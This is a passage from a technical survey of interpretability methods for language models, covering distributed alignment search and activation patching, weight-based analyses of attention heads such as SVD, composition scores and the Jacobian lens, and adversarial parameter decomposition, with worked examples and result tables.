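The map φ can work as a lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so φ can place the algorithm's variables for that input in whichever coordinates we choose. A swap then produces a combination of values, which φ⁻¹ can map to a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

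The theorem does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from data, but Sutter and colleagues trained flexible invertible networks as φ and got high scores on held-out pairs, even where the last assumption fails. Their task was similar to the one with Mary and John, and the hypothesis had one variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear φ, untrained Pythia language models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters scored 100%. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learn the task, even with training. The untrained models' hidden states still contain the words of the prompt, so a flexible φ can probably compute the order of the names itself.

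Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, so restricting φ to rotations does remove the worst of the problem. It leaves three others:

1. A low score becomes ambiguous. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly in all three. The variable could be stored nonlinearly in the third layer, or the flexible map could be computing it.
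2. Linear maps can also find too much. The direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear, and Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which methods of this kind scored above chance on random networks.
3. More than one algorithm may align with the same network, even with a simple map.

Although the method is restricted to linear maps, it can still handle curved features. For example, the weekdays lie on a circle, and swapping activations in the plane that contains the circle swaps the whole feature. Swapping fails when two variables share a direction, as in the onion representation, where the size of one number encodes a token's position.

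### A search that failed

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in multi-digit addition in Olmo 3 7B as the model wrote out its working. The pairs were sums of four-digit numbers in which the carry into the tens or hundreds column differed. Swapping the carry should change one digit of the answer and leave the rest alone. Dalton ran Boundless DAS on two versions of the model, using 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing the layer and position, and 64 for the final test:

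| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the learned subspace (of 4,096 dimensions) | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer, selection pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer, final test | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged, final test | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The subspaces filled about half of the hidden state but still did not capture the carry. Overfitting is one possible cause, since choosing a 2,102-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space involves about 4.2 million free parameters, far more than the number of training pairs. Scores were already low on the selection pairs, so the search had failed before the final test.

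Dalton's other attempts also failed. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value, but steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. Replacing whole hidden states at eight tokens in layer 27 never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

The carry might be spread over more tokens and layers than these swaps covered, or the model might store it nonlinearly. The hypothesis could also be wrong. A model that adds with periodic neurons, like the ones Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, might not have a separate variable for the carry. Dalton's results do not show which of these explanations is correct.

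### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

Scores between chance and 100% are the hardest to interpret, because the hypothesis could be slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right for some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate the inputs on which a hypothesis holds from the rest:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace, with DAS or another method.
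3. Connect two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, either from properties of the input or from SAE latents.

They demonstrated this on a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true half of the time. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one layer and token, this hypothesis had an accuracy of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs produced two groups, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true.

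A subspace that carries only C would explain both the groups and the score. After a swap, the model would compute its answer from the base's value of "A and B" and the source's value of C:

| "A and B" in base and source | Share of pairs | Swap gives the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both false | 9/16 | always |
| Both true | 1/16 | always |
| Different | 6/16 | only if C is true in the source, half of the time |

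The expected accuracy is 9/16 + 1/16 + 3/16 = 13/16, or 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

The next step is to add "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at a later token and an imperfect one at an earlier token. Li and colleagues sorted the inputs again for the imperfect alignment and found that A was another variable. They recovered the full formula this way.

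Accuracy within a group is weak evidence, because the group was chosen to contain inputs on which swaps succeed. In the group where "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so even a swap that does nothing would count as a success. The classifier's predictions on new inputs are more convincing evidence, as is a revised hypothesis that does better on all of them. Knowing the correct formula also helped in this example, but for a language model's own behaviour, someone would have to guess what the groups have in common.

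### Trained subspaces and plain patching

*Activation patching* makes the same kind of swap without training. It replaces a component's entire activation, such as the output of one attention head, with that component's activation on the source input. DAS can separate variables that share a component, but its trained parameters can overfit.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) compared patching with DAS on grammar. For example, "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, but with "that" in place of "who" it needs an object such as "her". They tested seven constructions with a similar gap. In Pythia 1B, patching pointed to largely the same few attention heads in the middle layers for all of them. Patching also gave consistent results on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, whereas the DAS results varied a good deal.

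Other comparisons favour DAS. Trinley and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which DAS was the best method for locating variables. Wu and colleagues found that DAS transferred the correct name through one part of GPT-2's attention layer in 13% of cases, while patching the whole activation there never did. But Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern in the MLP, where patching along the trained direction had an effect and patching the whole activation did not, so the 13% result needs the same checks.

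Patching requires no training, so it is a good way to find the layers and tokens where a DAS search is worthwhile. If the inputs differ in only one variable, patching the whole hidden state at one of these locations should already move the output towards the predicted answer.

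## Finding the subspace from attention weights and averaged derivatives

Probes need labelled examples, and swaps need pairs of inputs. For an attention head, we can also start from the weights, which limit what the head can read and write on any input.

GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional hidden states and 144 attention heads. Each head writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and its queries, keys and values each read from a subspace of at most 64. The dimensions of all the write subspaces add up to 9,216, twelve times the hidden state's 768, so the subspaces must overlap. Overlap between two heads' subspaces is therefore not evidence that one head uses what the other writes. We also need to know which directions matter most within each subspace.

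### Ranked pairs of directions

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's are orthogonal unit vectors, the v's are too, and the singular values σ are positive and decreasing. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms. In its output-value matrix, each term reads the source state along v_k and writes along u_k with strength σ_k. In its query-key matrix, the terms split up the attention score between positions i and j:

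x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = σ₁(u₁·x_i)(v₁·x_j) + σ₂(u₂·x_i)(v₂·x_j) + …

A term raises the score when the current state's dot product with u_k and the source state's dot product with v_k are both large in magnitude and have the same sign.

Singular vectors are orthogonal, but features often overlap. Suppose a head matches feature a at the current position with a′ at the source, and b with b′, so that W = aa′ᵀ + bb′ᵀ. Let all four vectors have length one, with a·b = 0.6 and a′·b′ = 0. The left singular vectors are then proportional to a + b and a − b, with singular values of 1.26 and 0.63. The SVD finds the plane spanned by a and b, but neither singular vector is a feature. If a and b were orthogonal, the two singular values would be equal, and the SVD could return any orthogonal pair of axes in the plane.

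### The composition score

To measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes, Elhage and colleagues proposed the *composition score* in their 2021 framework:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

W is the earlier head's output-value matrix. R is the matrix through which the later head reads: W_QK for its keys, the transpose of W_QK for its queries, and W_OV for its values. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

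Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, rewrites the score as a weighted average of squared cosines,

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl,

where θ_kl is the angle between the later head's k-th reading direction and the earlier head's l-th writing direction. The weights p_k and q_l are the shares of the squared singular values that belong to those directions. If one head's subspace is rotated at random, C² averages exactly 1/d, which in GPT-2 small corresponds to a C of 0.036.

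The score can miss a narrow connection. Suppose two heads each have 64 equal singular values and share exactly one direction, with all the others orthogonal. Then C is 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than half the chance level. Keeping only the earlier head's term for the shared direction raises C to 1/8, or 0.125, more than three times the chance level.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) scored single terms this way in GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task from the previous section. The four heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the order of the names are called *inhibition heads* because they reduce a later *mover head*'s attention to John, so that it copies Mary instead. Composition scores for whole matrices did not reliably separate pairs of heads known to interact from random pairs. The connection was clear with single terms,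 where one of the 64 terms of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head.

Each inhibition head affects the mover head mainly through one or two directions. A head in layer 3 that detects repeated names affects the inhibition heads through two directions. But Merullo and colleagues found no similarly small set of directions feeding into the keys of *induction heads*, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

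They tested the channels in three ways. First, they set one singular value to zero and measured the mover head's attention to Mary minus its attention to John. This difference usually fell by 7 to 14%. The effect is modest, but the edit removes only one of 64 terms in one of four heads.

Then they replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of its channel direction. A negative multiple made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and a positive one made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. This agrees with the earlier finding that these heads signal position. The inserted vector came from the weights, so the prompt could not have supplied this signal.

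Finally, they swapped the channel between prompts, which removed 97.5% of the preference for the right name and flipped 35% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had reached 111.5% and 45.1% on the same task with a direction computed from gradients. The weights alone gave nearly as good a subspace as optimisation did, without searching for a direction that happens to work.

The same channel helps to explain a failure in the *laundry list* task, where the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues moved the inhibition heads' outputs through the space spanned by three channel directions and recorded which object the mover head attended to. Each object had its own wedge of the space. With about ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up, and the model also does badly with that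 many objects.

Setting the three coordinates to a suitable region raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, close to the unmodified model's accuracy with four. However, the experimenters chose the region using the position of the correct answer. The gain therefore shows that the channel can direct the mover head's attention, but not that the model could compute where to direct it.

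### The directions that matter on one prompt

A term with a large singular value contributes nothing if the hidden states have no component along its directions. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) therefore choose the terms separately for each prompt, head and pair of positions. They compute every term of the attention score and discard the largest set whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 6, 4, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.5, the last five add up to −1, so they discard those five and keep 6 and 4. In GPT-2 small, this rule usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three.

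To find out which earlier heads produced the score, they project each head's output o at the current position onto the directions they kept:

contribution = Σ √σ_k (u_k·o).

For outputs at the source position, v_k replaces u_k. The square root splits each term's strength evenly between the two positions. Repeating this for the heads with large contributions traces a route back through the model from a single run, without any swaps.

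The raw score can mislead, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A term that adds 5 to the score of every source position has no effect on the attention weights, but the rule would still keep it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, correct this in a successor called ACC++:

1. Split the hidden state into the outputs of all earlier components, including MLPs and the embedding.
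2. Project each output onto each singular vector. Every combination of one component and one direction is a candidate.
3. Estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight after the softmax, using derivatives averaged along a path.
4. Remove candidates in order of their effect until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the connections to report.

An intermediate version had selected components and directions separately and used a linear stand-in for the softmax. On the Mary and John task, the new version needs far fewer connections:

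| Model | Connections, intermediate version | Connections, ACC++ | Share with an interpretable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most of these connections use a single singular direction. The interpretability test in the last column is lenient. A language model described each signal from text where the signal was strong, and the signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted such text significantly more often than it fitted random text.

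The removal step tests which signals one head's attention depends on, but that attention may have little to do with the model's answer. Franco and colleagues therefore also removed groups of signals and measured performance on the task. Performance often changed, even though the hidden states kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. When they translated the task into other languages, many of the same heads were involved, but often with different directions for different languages. A finding that a head reads a certain direction may therefore hold only for the kind of prompt used to trace it.

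### A map of every connection

Wang's communication map instead scores all possible direct connections in a model, including those to and from single neurons, without requiring a chosen task. Scoring takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia 6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

In GPT-2 small, 55% of the connections into later heads' keys scored at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% scored at least two below. Untrained models stayed at chance, so training produces this pattern. When half of all pairs score above chance, such a score doesn't single out a pair, so Wang compares each pair with others of the same type and the same distance apart in layers. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 connections between heads.

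These connections divide the heads into five groups, and one group of 30 heads contains all five known to perform induction. To test this group, Wang used prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The *induction gain* is how much better the model predicts the copy than the original. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the gain, compared with 1.9% for a typical random set with the same number of heads in each layer. Freezing only the five known heads removed 60.8%, so other heads in the group also contribute to induction.

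The same scores can also identify directions that many heads use. For a unit vector v, Wang adds up its squared coupling with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, and with the embedding and output matrices. The total is vᵀSv, where

S = Σ XXᵀ / ‖X‖²

and the sum runs over all these matrices X, each arranged so that its columns are directions in the residual stream. The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the most widely shared directions. From the top ten, Wang picks the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token. In models with rotary position encodings this last step needs activations too, because no weight matrix stores the positions.

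Projecting these two dimensions out of the stream at every layer had a drastic effect on copying. The table gives the share of the induction gain removed, with the increase in loss on ordinary text in brackets, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

| Model | Two directions from pooled weights | Top two principal components | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) | 0.2% (+0.1) |
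| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) | 0.1% (+0.0) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 78.0% (+7.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

Wang calls the plane "induction-critical", but the numbers in brackets make this hard to accept for the Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model whose loss rises by 8 or 9 nats predicts all text badly, including copied text. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, since the pooled directions harmed the prediction of ordinary text much less than the principal components did. Even there, the loss rose by 1.6 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell about fivefold on average.

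### From a subspace to the heads that read it

After an intervention has found a subspace, the weights can also show which heads are able to read it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* for stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. They worked mainly with Llama 3 70B.

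Prakash and colleagues hypothesized that the final token first holds a pointer indicating whether the answer is the first or second drink in the story, and that the model later uses this pointer to fetch the drink's name. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the answer is coffee. A second story mentions different drinks, and the answer is the first one, tea. Copying the pointer from the second story into the original should change the answer to beer, which is the answer to neither story. Copying the fetched name should change it to tea. They observed the answer switch to beer when they copied the final token's hidden state in layers 34 to 52, and to tea when they copied it after layer 56.

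To narrow the hidden state down to a subspace, they ran the model on 500 examples and computed the singular vectors of the hidden states, not of the weights. They then trained a mask that keeps or drops each vector. The training objective rewarded swaps that give the predicted answer and penalised the number of vectors kept. Unlike DAS, this method can only select from a fixed set of directions, so it has fewer parameters to overfit. They trained the mask on 80 pairs of stories and validated it on another 80. Swapping the selected subspace reproduced the effect of swapping the whole hidden state.

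To match the subspace to heads, put its k basis vectors in the columns of a matrix S. Prakash and colleagues scaled the columns of each layer's query matrix to length one and computed

score of a head = ‖Q_head S‖,

where Q_head is the part of the scaled matrix that belongs to the head. A large score means that the head's queries depend strongly on the subspace. For the pointer, high-scoring heads appeared in the later layers, which fits the timing of the swaps. For the fetched name they used the value matrices in place of the query matrices, and again found the strongest alignment in later layers.

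This gives a short list of heads to test. A head can score highly and still not use the pointer on these stories, if no earlier position has a key that matches the pointer. Scores for random subspaces of the same dimension would show what to expect by chance, and switching off the top heads would show whether the model depends on them.

### The Jacobian lens

Everything a head writes also passes through later layers before it affects the output. The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, summarises all those layers with one matrix per layer:

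J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ changes the final hidden state at the same or a later position t′. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives J_ℓ. The output matrix W_U has one row per vocabulary token, and so does the product W_U J_ℓ. The dot product of a row of W_U J_ℓ with a hidden state after layer ℓ estimates how strongly that state pushes the model toward producing the row's token, now or later in the text. The older *logit lens* applies W_U directly to the hidden state, as if J_ℓ were the identity.

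Each row is therefore a reading direction for everything downstream. Researchers also add rows to the hidden state to steer the model, but this also changes the scores of tokens with overlapping rows. To exchange one token for another, the Anthropic researchers write the relevant part of the hidden state as a weighted sum of the two tokens' rows, which accounts for their overlap, and then swap the two weights.

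There are more tokens than dimensions, so the rows can span the whole hidden space and do not define a smaller linear subspace. The researchers instead study the set of sums of a few rows with positive weights, which they call the *J-space*. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 rows were typically active at once, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what random directions explain.

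Many components nevertheless respond strongly to these directions. When the researchers fed single unit vectors to the next layer's MLP, rows of the lens produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The output vectors of neurons in the layer before produced outputs no larger than those from random directions.

Attention heads were scored on how strongly their output-value matrix amplifies a row and on whether the result still resembles that row more than the other rows. The top 1% of heads did well on both measures, so they read these directions at one position and write nearly the same ones at another. No group of heads did comparably well on a randomly rotated copy of the rows, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Switching off the top heads left 67% of the 25 highest-ranked lens tokens in place at the worst-affected layers, compared with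 86% for random heads in the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions with the top heads off, compared with 2% with the random heads off.

The MLP result follows partly from the method, because the derivatives pass through the same MLPs and their average favours directions that those MLPs amplify. An MLP may also respond differently to a unit vector on its own than to the same vector within a full hidden state. The evidence from the heads is stronger, because a head can be sensitive to a direction without copying it unchanged.

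The lens can only find concepts that have their own token, so it has no row for twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits. Averaging also makes each row a noisy estimate, which probably matters more for editing a hidden state than for reading it. But the lens takes little compute to make, because ten prompts give nearly as good a result as a thousand. Several of the findings have been replicated in Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens made from 25 prompts.

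The Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, it ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested, often by thousands of places in the early layers. In GPT-2 medium, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, and by a single place. This is partly expected, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and the Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the very next token. But the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens two to five places ahead, which it should be good at. Computing it from 150 prompts instead of 30 did not improve its next-token results. The shared directions may only form in larger models, and nobody has shown at what size.

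### Where the weights mislead

Singular values rank directions by how strongly a head *would* respond to them, whether or not real hidden states vary along them. Suppose an output-value matrix has one term with a singular value of 10 and another with a singular value of 1, and real hidden states vary by 0.01 along the first and by 5 along the second. The first term then varies the output by 0.1 and the second by 5, so ranking by singular value puts them in the wrong order. For an output-value matrix, multiplying each singular value by the standard deviation of v_k·h on real text corrects the order. For the same reason, Wang describes the communication map as showing potential connections, not how much they are used.

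The fixed part of normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and leaving it out also gives the wrong directions. If a matrix reads along (1, 1) and the learned numbers are 1 and 3, the head reads along (1, 3), which is 27 degrees away. The remaining scale factor depends on the input, so the weights cannot include it. If the hidden state is four times as long in layer 10 as in layer 3, a vector that a head writes in layer 3 has a quarter of the effect on a head in layer 10 that it would have had if the length had stayed the same. The composition score between the two heads is the same in both cases.

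Rotary position encodings cause a similar problem for queries and keys. They insert a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends on the distance between the two positions, so each distance has its own query-key matrix. Merullo and colleagues could not compute their query and key scores for models with rotary encodings. Franco and colleagues move the rotation into the hidden states, which leaves a single matrix to decompose, but the transformed states are no longer the ones that earlier heads wrote.

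MLPs are the largest gap. A composition score of zero rules out a direct connection between two heads, but an MLP between them can still connect them indirectly by reading the earlier head's output and writing along a direction that the later head reads. ACC++ can trace a head's attention back to an MLP, but its connections all lead into attention heads, so it does not explain how the MLP computed its output.

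The Jacobian lens includes MLPs, but replaces each one with its average slope. A ReLU neuron that is active on 10% of inputs therefore gets a tenth of the slope it has when active. If a gated neuron adds its output vector as often as it subtracts it, its slopes along one of its two reading directions can cancel in the average. The lens then shows no effect along that direction, even though the neuron changes the output every time.

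## Splitting the weights into simple parts

Singular vectors have to be orthogonal, so they often mix features that overlap. *Parameter decomposition* also writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where part c reads along v_c and writes along u_c. But these vectors may point in any direction, and there may be more parts than dimensions. Training looks for a sum in which the model needs only a few parts on any one input.

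### Choosing between sums

Suppose the hidden states contain three features that vary separately, with writing directions w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w₃ = (0, 0, 1). A later layer multiplies the state by a matrix W with rows (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1.25, 0). At best, a dictionary trained on the hidden states returns w₁, w₂ and w₃. It includes feature 3, although W sends that feature to zero, and it does not give the directions along which W reads the other two. A sum of two parts does:

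- v₁ = (1, −0.75, 0) and u₁ = (1, 0)
- v₂ = (0, 1.25, 0) and u₂ = (1, 1)

Since v₁·w₂ and v₂·w₁ are both zero, each feature uses one part. The weights alone allow many other sums, but these need more parts:

| Way of splitting W | Parts for feature 1 alone | Parts for feature 2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| One part per row | 1 | 2 |
| Singular value decomposition | 2 | 2 |
| u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 | 1 |

If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, nothing would favour the last row, so the result depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

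### From attributions to random ablations

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was a full set of the network's weights, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the network's memory. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most, kept the top k, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Gradients are often poor predictors of the effect of removing a part, and nobody knows the right k for a real model in advance.

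Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full sets of weights with rank-one parts of single matrices. They trained small networks, instead of using gradients, to predict which parts the model did not need on a given input. They then shrank those parts by random amounts and penalised any change in the output. This recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. But each small network took only one token at a time as input, so it could not treat two occurrences of "bank" in a sentence differently. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) added a small attention layer so that the prediction could depend on other tokens.

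### The adversarial version

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains as follows:

1. Give each matrix a fixed number of parts, plus a remainder Δ that makes the sum exact. A penalty keeps Δ small.
2. Run the original model on some text. A second transformer takes the vectors entering every weight matrix, at all tokens, and predicts an *importance* g between 0 and 1 for each part at each token.
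3. Multiply each part by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r lies between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays whole. A part with g = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, depending on r. The remainder Δ always has g = 0.
4. Run the model with these altered parts and measure how far its next-token probabilities move from the original ones. Do this with random values of r, and again with values that gradient ascent has adjusted to do as much damage as possible.
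5. Update the parts and the second transformer to reduce both kinds of damage and the importances.

Without the penalty on the importances, the second transformer could mark every part as important and perform perfectly. A single part can serve two unrelated purposes, because two rank-one matrices with the same reading direction add up to another rank-one matrix. A further penalty, which grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a part is important, breaks up such parts.

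The ablations have to cover every combination of unimportant parts because removing them all at once is too easy a test. A lookup table could pass that test by having a separate part for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, with all the other parts marked as unimportant there. It fails when some of those other parts are left on.

Testing random combinations can still miss serious errors. Suppose the decomposition contains 100 pairs of parts that write +1 and −1 along the same direction, all marked as unimportant. Removing both members of each pair changes nothing. Shrinking every part by its own random amount typically leaves an error of about 4, because the errors partly cancel. An adversarial search can find the combination that removes all the negative parts and keeps all the positive ones, which gives an error of 100.

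However, an unrestricted search would be too strict. With features in superposition, even a correct decomposition has many inactive parts that each add a little interference, and the search could keep only the interference of one sign. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same r for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so the search has to find faults that many texts share.

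A mechanism may need several parts from different matrices. To group them, Bushnaq and colleagues start with every part on its own and merge pairs while this lowers a total penalty. With k groups, each use of a group adds log₂k + α × (number of parts in it) to the penalty. The researcher chooses the constant α, which strongly affects what gets merged. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, two equally frequent parts are merged if they coincide on more than 13% of their uses, but with α = 60 they have to coincide on about 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and mostly interpreted single parts.

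### A decomposed language model

The model has 67 million parameters, four layers, six attention heads per layer and 768-dimensional hidden states. Its 24 attention and MLP matrices received 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of them were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

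| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts therefore add up to nearly the original weights, but keeping only the few that count as important on each token loses a noticeable amount of the model's ability. Adversarial ablations of the supposedly unimportant parts do much more damage. The output diverged from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search and by 25 nats after 160. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so some combinations of these parts are essential to the model.

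Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, and each time 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Activation dictionaries tend to use more latents when more are available. Over a similar range, *transcoders*, which imitate an MLP with a sparse dictionary, used almost every latent they had. Splitting one mechanism into many narrow parts does not help in VPD, because switching the extra parts back on makes the output too large.

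### Attention parts that span several heads

The query matrix of a layer stacks the matrices of all its heads. A query part therefore has one reading vector v_c and a writing vector with a separate segment u_c for each head. The attention score of a head is a sum over pairs of a query part c and a key part k:

score = Σ (v_c·x_i)(u_cᵀ R u_k)(v_k·x_j),

where R is the rotation that rotary position encodings apply for the distance between positions i and j. The rotation affects only the middle factor, so the reading directions v_c and v_k are the same at every distance. Singular vectors of the combined query-key matrix lack this advantage.

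In the second layer, one query part is important on 97% of tokens and one key part on 99.8%. In several heads, their middle factor is large at short distances and small or negative at long ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. Attending to recent tokens is thus one mechanism spread over several heads, although one head does it most strongly. Most parts have weights in several heads, but this is weaker evidence for shared mechanisms, because the method penalises one part that serves six heads less than six separate parts.

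Another query part reads verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its dot product with the hidden state is large on most of these verbs, but its importance is usually high only after words like "it" or "there". This is because it interacts strongly with two key parts in the same head, one that reads "it" and another that reads mainly "there". In "she is", neither key part responds, so the query part has little effect on attention. The query part and the key part for "it" can also wrongly match a verb with an "it" from an unrelated earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues inferred this circuit from the interaction strengths and example texts, without an ablation like the one for recent tokens.

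### Do the heads read the same information?

If several heads attend to the same recent tokens, they might copy the same information or different information. To compare what two heads a and b read, Bushnaq and colleagues compute M = W_OVᵀW_OV for each head and take

similarity = tr(M_a M_b) / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For what they write, M is W_OV W_OVᵀ. The similarity is 1 when two heads weight the same directions equally and 0 when their subspaces are orthogonal. Two random heads of this size score about 0.14.

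Like a ranking by singular values, the raw score ignores how much hidden states vary along each direction. For example, two heads that each read two coordinates with equal strength and share one of them score 0.5, even if real hidden states barely vary along the shared coordinate. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore scale each direction by how much real hidden states vary along it before computing M, and scale the random heads the same way.

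Five heads in the second layer seem to take part in attending to recent tokens. Their reading similarities to one another were close to the random level or slightly below it, and their writing similarities were close to it or slightly above. This weakly suggests that the heads copy different information. One head can read at most 128 of the 768 dimensions, so the layer could copy more by spreading the same attention pattern over several heads.

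### Editing one part

A part can also serve as a handle for changing the model. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". In one of them they kept the reading vector v and replaced the writing vector u with one that raises the probability of the letter "o", to turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edited matrix is

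W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ,

where ô is the unit vector for "o" in the model's output matrix and α now sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v·h is negative on emoticons.

The edit worked, but fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, which adds a small trained matrix to the same weights, did better when it had enough data. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed other text less than the edit did for the same effect on emoticons. With only ten examples, the adapter did less damage than the edit to the tokens around an emoticon but more to the rest of the text. Emoticons were chosen because the model had parts devoted to them, so a typical edit would probably work less well.

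### Larger models

The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. The transformer that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. By a rough count, training it took about twice as much computation as training the original model.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. A language model saw four texts on which a part was active and one on which another part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Chance is 20%. They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen SAE latent, and compared how selectively this changed the latent with removing the same number of random parts. A ratio above 1 is better than random:

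| Model | VPD: odd one out | VPD: edit ratio | Cao and colleagues' method: odd one out | Cao and colleagues' method: edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 0.9 | 68% | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 0.5 | 62% | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 22% | 0.9 | 57% | 6.7 |

VPD's failure here may be partly due to its settings. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for it on all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance penalty and the learning rates usually need tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues also trained it on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original work.

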